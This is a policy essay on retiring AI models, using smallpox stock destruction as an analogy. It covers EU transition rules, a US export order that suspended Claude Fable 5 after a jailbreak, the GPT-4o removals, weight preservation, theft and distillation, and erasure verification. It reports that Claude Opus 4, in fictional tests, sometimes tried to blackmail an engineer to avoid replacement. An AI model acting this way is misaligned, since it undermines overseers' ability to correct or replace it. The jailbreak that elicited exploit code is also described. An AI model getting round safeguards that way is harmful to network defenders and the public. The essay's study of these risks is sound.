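People who want the virus destroyed worry most about an accident. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory and almost certainly caught the virus from it. The two laboratories that still hold the virus are far more secure, and inspectors have repeatedly found that they meet international standards. But People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a comment for the 2024 Assembly, notes that the inspectors keep finding things to improve. Most of the experts who wanted destruction in 1999 agreed that the virus might yield useful knowledge, but they were more worried about its release.

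Someone could also steal the virus. A thief would need only a very small sample, since the virus multiplies, whereas someone who stole a few shells from a chemical weapons depot would have only those shells. Guards and inventories reduce the risk of theft at both laboratories that hold the virus, but destroying the stocks would remove it.

It is also harder for the United States and Russia to ask others not to work with dangerous viruses while they insist on keeping smallpox. Other countries gave up their samples, and some sent them to the two laboratories. Two nuclear powers now keep a virus that nobody else may have, much like the exception for five countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, blames American and Russian refusals for the repeated "temporary" permissions.

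The argument for destruction was probably strongest between 1996 and 1999, when most of the countries that replied supported it and no smallpox drug was close to approval. Destruction would have prevented some research, and the world might not have tecovirimat today. The two laboratories have since kept the virus for another quarter of a century without any known escape. This record is reassuring, but it can't show that the risk is small enough, because a single escape could kill a great many people.

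### When the information survives

Even the experts who voted for destruction in 1999 planned to keep some material. All nine agreed that both laboratories should keep copied pieces of the virus's DNA, along with killed virus for use in tests for mpox. By the end of 2001, researchers had read the full genetic sequences of ten samples. A published sequence is text that anyone can copy. In 2023 the advisory committee recommended that the laboratories finish sequencing their remaining samples and publish the results, and both laboratories agreed.

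Researchers then showed that a sequence could be enough to recover a virus by making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. They told the advisory committee in 2016 and published the work in January 2018. An independent group advising WHO had concluded in 2015 that advances in synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. The Assembly accepted in 2016 that it had become possible to recreate the smallpox virus itself.

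The smallpox virus's genetic sequence is public, and WHO tries to control its use to make live virus. Under its 2016 rules, nobody may try to produce live smallpox virus from DNA, and no laboratory except the two official ones may hold DNA covering more than 20% of the virus's genetic material. These rules are recommendations, and governments have to write them into their own laws or safety guidelines.

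Forgotten samples caused a different problem. In June 2014 staff at a facility in the United States found 16 decades-old vials that were labeled as smallpox or looked as if they might contain it. Six held live virus, including one previously unknown strain. The American government had not known the vials were there, much as Albania had not known about some of its chemical weapons. If both official laboratories had destroyed their stocks in 1999, heads of state would have signed certificates of destruction, as the experts wanted, but six vials of live virus would have remained for another fifteen years.

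The vials also gave WHO a small test of supervised destruction. Scientists tested and sequenced the virus, then destroyed all the samples in front of WHO staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses. South Africa had destroyed its copied pieces of smallpox DNA in the same way in January of that year. Witnesses can confirm the destruction only of the samples they see, so others could still exist elsewhere.

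People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that destroying the official stocks now achieves less, because it could no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good when someone might recreate the virus or find another vial. If the disease can return from elsewhere, better drugs and vaccines are also more useful, which strengthens the case for continuing research.

But destroying the stocks would still remove the risk of an escape from the two laboratories, whether or not somebody else could build the virus. The possible benefit of keeping the stocks has changed, so the disagreement depends on how much the treatments would improve with further work on live virus, which the advisory committee has never quantified.

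The other conclusion is that the world needs the supervised samples less. In 1999, two experts wanted to keep the virus because it might one day provide valuable information. Much of that information now exists as published sequences, and governments could authorize scientists to recreate the virus if an important need arose. In an outbreak, doctors could also collect the virus from patients.

This is a good argument for destroying samples that nobody is studying, especially after scientists have sequenced them. It is weaker for the few strains that scientists use to test drugs today. Destroying those strains and recreating them later would require an exception to the ban on building the virus, which could set a worse precedent than keeping a small supervised stock. The two sides could have compromised by destroying most of the roughly 500 samples and keeping a handful. In 2001 the committee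 agreed to consider whether the laboratories needed such a wide range of samples, but the Assembly's later decisions have treated the collections as a whole.

Under an agreement on AI models, a laboratory allowed to keep a model until it finished its research might well keep it permanently. Deleting the official copies would also achieve less if anyone else had the weights.

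## How deployed AI models have been exempted, suspended and retired so far

No government appears to have set an end date for a frontier AI model. But the European Union has given existing models extra time to meet new rules, the United States has forced two models offline for more than two weeks, and companies regularly withdraw their own models.

### The EU's extra time for older models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. The European Commission's rough test for such a model is that it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document these models, summarize the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the largest models, they must also assess and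 reduce serious risks.

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The extra time lets them adapt their older models, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains. This form of grandfathering delays duties but doesn't retire any models. A developer that complies by the deadline may offer the model for as long as it likes. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply, or ask it to withdraw the model.

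The deadline may matter little in practice because companies replace their models quickly. Anthropic's list of retirement dates, *Model deprecations*, shows that by mid-June 2026 the company had retired every Claude model released before August 2025 on the platforms it runs. Anthropic still offers limited access to only one of them, Claude Opus 3.

The Act treats older high-risk systems differently. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Those already on the market when the high-risk duties begin to apply are exempt from them indefinitely, unless someone significantly changes their design. According to the Act's introduction, this means much the same as a "substantial modification", a change that the developer didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. That test is awkward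 to apply to older systems, since many never went through such an assessment.

Suppose an employer uses an exempt program to rank written applications. The program stays exempt if the supplier repairs a fault, but has to meet all the high-risk requirements if the supplier rebuilds it to judge video interviews as well. The Washington Naval Treaty limited how far an owner could rebuild an old battleship, whereas the Act allows any rebuilding, but the rebuilt system loses its exemption. A supplier therefore has a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a new design would make it safer.

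Article 111 has no such rule for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an improved version of an old model apparently keeps the 2027 deadline.

The exemption is temporary for some older systems. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, according to *Article 111*, a guide to the provision. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and borders, have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring apply to old and new systems alike.

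In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review, this law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Commission's proposal moved the cut-off for older high-risk systems to the same dates, so a system first sold in 2027 would also count as old. The proposal kept the deadline for older general-purpose models at 2 August 2027. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also keeps the deadline for the shared databases.

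### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, the requirement applied "until further notice" and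 the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The letter didn't tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). By midnight it had disabled both models for all users worldwide. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* attributes this to a control that works poorly on software. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

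Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for something. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

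It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the weights stay in the supplier's data center. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might obtain much of the technology by using the model's answers for distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

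A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on it, so the legal question remains open.

### Whether the danger justified the order

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter didn't say what had prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

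Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The company concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work.

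If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 did very little to stop attackers, who could have used a model that was still on sale. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, and the government hasn't published its own assessment. The tests also covered only one technique, and a model that leaks something harmless under one prompt might leak something worse under another.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the bureau had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not have to. Skipping the review let the bureau act within days of the release, but it also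 meant that no other department had to agree that the danger was real.

More than 170 technology executives objected in an open letter that the order took the strongest tools away from people defending computer networks, DW reported. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

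### How the models came back

On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before losing access for nineteen.

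The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, so some customers got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic trained the classifier in about two weeks and didn't need to alter the underlying model.

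The letter of 30 June also lists three promises Anthropic made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter doesn't define what would trigger this and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Fable 5's return was therefore more conditional than its original release.

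Nobody seems to have measured the losses the suspension caused. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that cybersecurity and technology customers were frustrated. Legion, which builds AI tools for lawyers, claimed in its lawsuit that each day without Fable 5 made it less likely to survive (TechSpot). A company that is suing has good reason to stress its losses, and it is hard to see how Legion could have become so dependent on a product in three days. Because customers had so little time to become dependent, the suspension is a poor test of what would happen if governments retired a model that people had used for five years.

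The suspension is better evidence of how fast a government can act. One official ended worldwide access to a hosted model within hours with a single letter under existing law. He didn't need to send an inspector, because one American company, Anthropic, controlled the service and chose to obey. The letter didn't require Anthropic to delete anything, so it still had the weights and could restore the service quickly.

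### GPT-4o and users who wanted it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others said they had lost a companion and found GPT-5 cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly withdrawing a model they relied on for work had been a mistake.

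OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time after 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, the weekly figure OpenAI gave in October 2025, that would be

800,000,000 × 0.001 = 800,000 people

The true number was probably lower, because fewer people use the service on any one day. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o, because free users had been unable to choose it since August. The remaining users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

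The warmth that people missed in GPT-4o was closely related to what critics feared about it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model flatter its users, and several families later sued the company, blaming conversations with GPT-4o for suicides. If a review meeting listened only to a model's most devoted users, it could keep the model because it had made people dependent on it.

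### Notice periods

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The table compares some of its retirements with the removals of GPT-4o and the suspension of Fable 5.

| Model | Released | Announcement | End of normal access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | May 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
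| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | – | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (suspended) | June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | About 90 minutes |
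| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 60 days |

Anthropic used to give about six months' notice before retiring a model, but now gives only the minimum it promises. Opus 3 was available for 22 months and Opus 4.1 for a year, and the company now typically promises to keep a new model available for at least a year. A fixed service period of five years under a training freeze would keep models available several times longer than Anthropic does now.

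Sixty days' notice may be enough for a customer with engineers. Anthropic emails developers who use a model directly, lets them export records of which programs still call it, and advises them to test a replacement well before the retirement date. But an office that bought a finished product might not hear of the change at all. When a law office asks its drafting software for a letter, the software sends a request that names a particular model. After the retirement date, that request returns an error, and the software stops drafting until someone changes the name. It may still fail after that, because Anthropic's newer models reject some settings that older ones accepted, such as a custom "temperature", which controls how varied the answers are.

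Companies can retire models on such short notice because they nearly always have a better one to offer. Anthropic recommends a replacement for each model on its list. It explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it has to retire old models to make room for new ones, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. A training freeze would remove this reason for retiring models, much as the halt on new battleships removed the duty to scrap old ones.

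A model that Anthropic has retired may also remain available elsewhere for a while, because Amazon and Google offer Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public. The promise also covers any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Storing a model's weights costs little compared with serving the model to customers, and Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again.

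Anthropic gives several reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers lose the chance to study old models and compare them with new ones. Anthropic also thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative reason.

The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued against its replacement by acceptable means, but it sometimes behaved harmfully when the scenario left no other way to avoid being replaced. In the best-known test, it often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible for replacing it. These situations were artificial, and no retired model is known to have resisted retirement outside a test. But if models behaved this way in real work, announcing a retirement date years ahead could itself be a risk,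 because a model acting as an agent might come across the date while it still had access to its owner's computers. Anthropic hopes to reduce the risk partly through training and partly by making retirement less final.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records the answers. In the trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for those users. Anthropic doesn't promise to act on what models ask for, and it acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that an interview's setting can bias the answers.

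Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. The company chose it because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and says it can't yet afford to do the same for every model. A model that a company calls "retired" can therefore still answer thousands of people's questions, so an agreement couldn't rely on company announcements as evidence that a model had stopped running.

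An agreement that required owners to destroy retired models would force Anthropic to break its promise to keep them. The company could more easily accept an agreement that required the weights to be sealed under outside supervision.

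## What retirement can achieve when a model can be copied

Anthropic can promise to keep every model it has released because a model is a file, and files are cheap to store. Anyone else who gets the file can keep it just as cheaply. The effect of retiring a model under an agreement therefore depends on who has copies when the permission ends and how much they can do with them.

### How long a copy takes

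Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral offers as an open-weight model, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, another word for weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they fill about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10¹² bits. A 10 Gbit/s link, which is nothing special in a data center, carries 10¹⁰ bits a second:

8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 840 seconds = 14 minutes

Running the copy takes more equipment, but not much. Sixteen H100s, the most that would go unmonitored under the MIRI draft, have 1,280 GB of memory. The weights would fit, leaving about 230 GB to store the conversations in progress. Owners can also round the weights to 4 bits each, usually with a small loss of quality. Mistral says its previous model, the 675-billion-parameter Large 3, runs in a 4-bit format on a single server of H100s.

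Some models are too big for this. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether it would fit.

MIRI chose a limit of sixteen chips to make secret training slow. Running an old model takes little more than enough memory to hold it, so the limit helps much less with enforcing retirement.

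### Weights that one company holds

Retirement works best while one company has all the copies of a model. The company can shut down the service within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and its customers have no copy of their own to run.

Even so, the company has a lot to delete or seal. If it runs a model on 10,000 chips, with 16 chips per copy, it has 625 copies in memory. It also has backups, checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training), versions with rounded weights, and versions post-trained for particular customers. Inspectors would need a list of them all.

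*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to register a hash of every checkpoint with an independent body. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so the company gives away no secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an inspector could compare two hashes to confirm that a company is running the same model that evaluators tested, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough for rival states to rely on this. Hashes identify only exact copies. Rounding the weights changes the hash completely while hardly changing the model, so a register helps an honest owner prove what it is running but is a poor way to search for a hidden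 copy.

### Weights that several hosts or states hold

Amazon and Google host Claude models alongside Anthropic, so retiring a Claude model everywhere means getting all three companies to stop running it. That is manageable while all three answer to the same government. Retirement is harder when customers run a model on their own servers, as Mistral lets them do with Large 3, because the supplier can't switch those servers off.

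The equal percentage cuts used for chemical weapons would not work for copies of a model. If the United States and China each agreed to give up a dangerous model, a state that deleted nine of its ten copies could still do everything it could do before, and could replace the nine within hours. The two states could instead reduce, in equal steps, the number of chips allowed to run the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

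Even after two states had retired a model, each would still suspect the other of keeping a copy. Sealing the weights might therefore be safer than destroying them. If both states could reopen a sealed copy once either was caught cheating, a hidden copy would give the cheating state only a short advantage. Under an agreement to destroy the weights, the state that complied would have no copy to restore.

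### Stolen weights

An agreement can't retire a copy whose holder is unknown. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted them online, and Meta never regained control of them.

States could probably steal weights even from a company that tried much harder to protect them. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a government could bribe or coerce employees, exploit flaws in networking software, or tamper with hardware before delivery. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center design that could protect a trained model from the most capable states, with links that carry data in only one direction. The need for a special design suggests that ordinary data centers are vulnerable to those states. A simpler precaution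 is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 100 Mbit/s, the 14-minute copy would take about 23 hours, which would give guards more time to notice, but the limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Retirement can still prevent future thefts. A model in service is held in the memory of hundreds of servers that technicians must be able to reach, while a sealed model can be kept in one vault.

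But once a thief has the weights, retirement could make things worse. If a criminal group had stolen Astra, deleting OpenAI's copies would take away a tool that defenders could use to find software flaws before the criminals did. A review meeting that learned of such a theft might sensibly end public access but let defenders keep the model for longer.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments can order hosting companies to stop serving it and websites to remove the file. This would end most commercial use, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds no technical obstacle to restricting publication. It gives much lower ratings to designs that would make published weights safer, such as models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody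 can retrain for dangerous purposes. These designs don't yet have even working prototypes. The parties therefore have to act before publication.

There may be little time before open-weight models match today's best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It had earlier put the lag at three months.

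The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

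Suppose the parties choose 31 December 2026 as the cut-off date. With a four-month lag, the best model that anyone could download that day would be roughly as able as the best closed model of late August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so an open-weight equal would be due in early January 2027, or in May if the lag is eight months. Moving the cut-off date by a few months could thus decide whether a model as able as Astra is ever free to download. (The index averages many skills, so an open model that matched Astra overall might be considerably worse at hacking. Its developer might also decide not to publish it.)

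Under a training freeze, developers of open models couldn't catch up by training larger ones, but the owner of a closed model could still publish its weights. Owners have the least commercial reason to guard a model shortly before they have to retire it, and publishing the weights even once would permanently undo the retirement. The agreement therefore needs to ban publishing the weights of retained models, starting no later than the cut-off date.

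The short lag also limits what the parties could gain by retiring only closed models. If hosting companies could go on serving open-weight models, customers would move to models four to eight months behind, and the law office might hardly notice the difference in its letters.

### What other models have already learned

A developer can also transfer much of a model's ability to another model without copying its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and removes the bad ones. The developer then trains a second model to predict the remaining answers, which makes it more likely to work through a problem the way the first model did.

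In the January 2025 report that introduced R1, DeepSeek described training six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems worked out with an R1 checkpoint. The model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it solved 47.0%.

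If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the training software went through them twice, the 32-billion-weight model needed about

2 × 8 × 10⁵ × 5 × 10³ × 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than a sixth of the amount that needs approval under the MIRI draft. The examples would fill roughly 16 GB, which the 10 Gbit/s link could carry in 13 seconds.

Deleting R1 would leave all six smaller models intact. It would also leave the saved text, which a developer could use to train more small models, much as scientists made horsepox from synthetic DNA without a sample of the virus.

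DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but companies also complain that rivals distill their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures are Anthropic's, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

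A distilled model is less complete than a copy because it learns only what its training examples cover, and a small one stores fewer facts than the original. Retiring the original also stops it from producing new examples. But after five years of public availability, anyone who wanted to distill a retained model would have had plenty of time to collect examples from it.

### Proving that a computer has erased a model

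An owner that agrees to destroy a model can prove that a particular computer no longer holds it. An inspector sends the computer enough random numbers to fill its memory, then asks for the numbers stored at randomly chosen places. Random numbers can't be compressed, so the computer can give the right answers only if it has overwritten its previous contents. Engineers call this a proof of secure erasure. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software version to 2010.

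Sending that much data takes a long time, so in a 2011 design the computer generates the numbers itself from a short key. Each number depends on earlier ones, and a computer that has deleted one needs many steps to recalculate it. The inspector allows enough time to look up a stored number but not to recalculate a deleted one.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports tests of this method by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The main processor in the test computer managed 40.9 million steps a second, or 40,900 in the one millisecond that the team assumed for a reply. The team therefore arranged the calculation so that replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps, and a computer that cheated would answer too late.

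The inspector doesn't have to check every number. If a computer has 15 TB of storage and its owner secretly keeps a 1.05 TB model there, the model takes up 7% of the space. The chance that 100 random questions all miss it is

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007

The main difficulty is speed. The team estimates from tests on H200 chips that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would need 43 minutes to overwrite its working memory, but more than 24 hours with its disks included. The computers also have to overwrite everything at the same time, or the owner could move the model from one disk to the next ahead of the test. The software that does the overwriting might need up to about 1 GB to stay untouched, roughly a thousandth of the space a model like Mistral Large 4 needs.

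Most designs also assume that the computer gets no outside help during the test, since a second computer could supply the answers. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three designs and proves them secure even with an outside helper, as long as the connection to the helper is fairly slow.

A successful erasure test covers only the computer or disk tested. No known method can show that no other copy exists, and inspectors of chemical weapons faced the same limit with stocks that a country had never declared. Proof of erasure is better suited to the narrower task of clearing a data center before monitoring begins. If inspectors have the owner wipe the whole center first, any model they later find there must have arrived through connections they were watching.

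### Checking that a retired model isn't running at scale

If the aim is to end large-scale use, inspectors need to know what the large data centers are running, but they don't need to find every copy of the model.

Much of the testing so far concerns whether chips are training a model or running one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites two recent studies that told these apart with 97% and 98% accuracy, one using the electric current a chip drew and the other using the chip's own sensors. This would help enforce a training freeze but would do much less for retirement, because chips run retired and permitted models in the same way, and two models of similar size and design probably draw similar amounts of power. The paper's own method is closer to what retirement needs. Its software learns the pattern of current that the declared work produces and flags anything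 else, though it was meant mainly to catch hidden training.

A test that is 97% accurate would give the wrong result for about 300 of 10,000 chips tested separately, so inspectors would need further evidence before accusing a government of cheating.

Cankaya's proposal would identify the model itself. A device on the data center's outgoing cables would compute hashes of all traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner kept the readable data. The inspectors would later choose moments at random, and the owner would have to supply the data for those moments to isolated computers inside the building, which would rerun the requests on the model the owner claimed to have used. If a retired model had written the original answers, the new ones would not match. The inspectors would never see the law office's letters. If one request in a thousand had gone to a retired model,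 5,000 random checks would miss it less than 1% of the time.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth. But the design is a working draft with many open engineering questions, such as how to install the devices securely. It also covers only the computers whose cables are monitored. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which develops a similar device, explicitly excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

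Inspectors could start with simpler methods. Choussat and Khoja would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could enter the buildings and read messages, code and records of every job run on the chips. They could notice a retired model running on a few dozen chips if the job appeared in the records. The inspectors could also limit how much computation a company spends on running models for itself and how long agents may work unsupervised. Companies would object that this exposes their secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that rival states can already steal those secrets. If they are right, a rival may also have stolen the model that a company is retiring.

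Whistleblower programs would need no new technology either. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance, three based on hardware and three on people. They expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until engineers have made much more progress, and say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal service has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so is

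1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With five people it is about 5%. Both figures are probably too high, because real conspirators would choose colleagues they trusted, but a large service is still much harder to keep secret than a small one.

Searches for undeclared data centers from outside also find large ones more easily. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, software analyzing satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

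These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, the authors can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and the authors guess that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, far more than the 0.1% Krueger expects governments to miss, although governments could use sales and tax records that outside researchers can't see.

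| Method | What it could reveal | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running sampled requests | A retired model answering requests on declared chips | Declared data centers of any size, once they have the equipment | Unfinished technology |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | Records of retired models in use, including inside the company | Companies that admit inspectors | Exposes company secrets |
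| Whistleblowers | Any secret use | Projects that involve many people | Small, loyal teams |
| Satellite images | Undeclared data centers | Above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents | Deliberate concealment |

Each of these methods either works better against large operations than small ones or depends on the owner having declared the site. Inspectors could therefore be reasonably confident that no company was serving a retired model to millions of people, but not that nobody was running one on a few servers in an office basement.

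### Whether retirement is pointless

If a model has been stolen or published, retiring it could leave criminals and cheating governments with copies after honest owners have given theirs up. But they would still need chips to run it, and chips can't be copied in 14 minutes as a model can.

Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion of its weights for each token, so one token takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. If sixteen H100s run a model like it at 5% of their top speed, a cautious assumption for inference, they produce

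16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.05 ÷ (8.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 9,600 tokens a second

The table compares this with two larger fleets of chips. It assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that the chips are never idle, and that customers pay $2.10 per million output tokens, Mistral's price for Large 4.

| H100s | Tokens per second | Agents at once | Possible sales per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9,600 | 190 | $0.6 million |
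| 10,000 | 6 million | 120,000 | $400 million |
| 100,000 | 60 million | 1.2 million | $4 billion |

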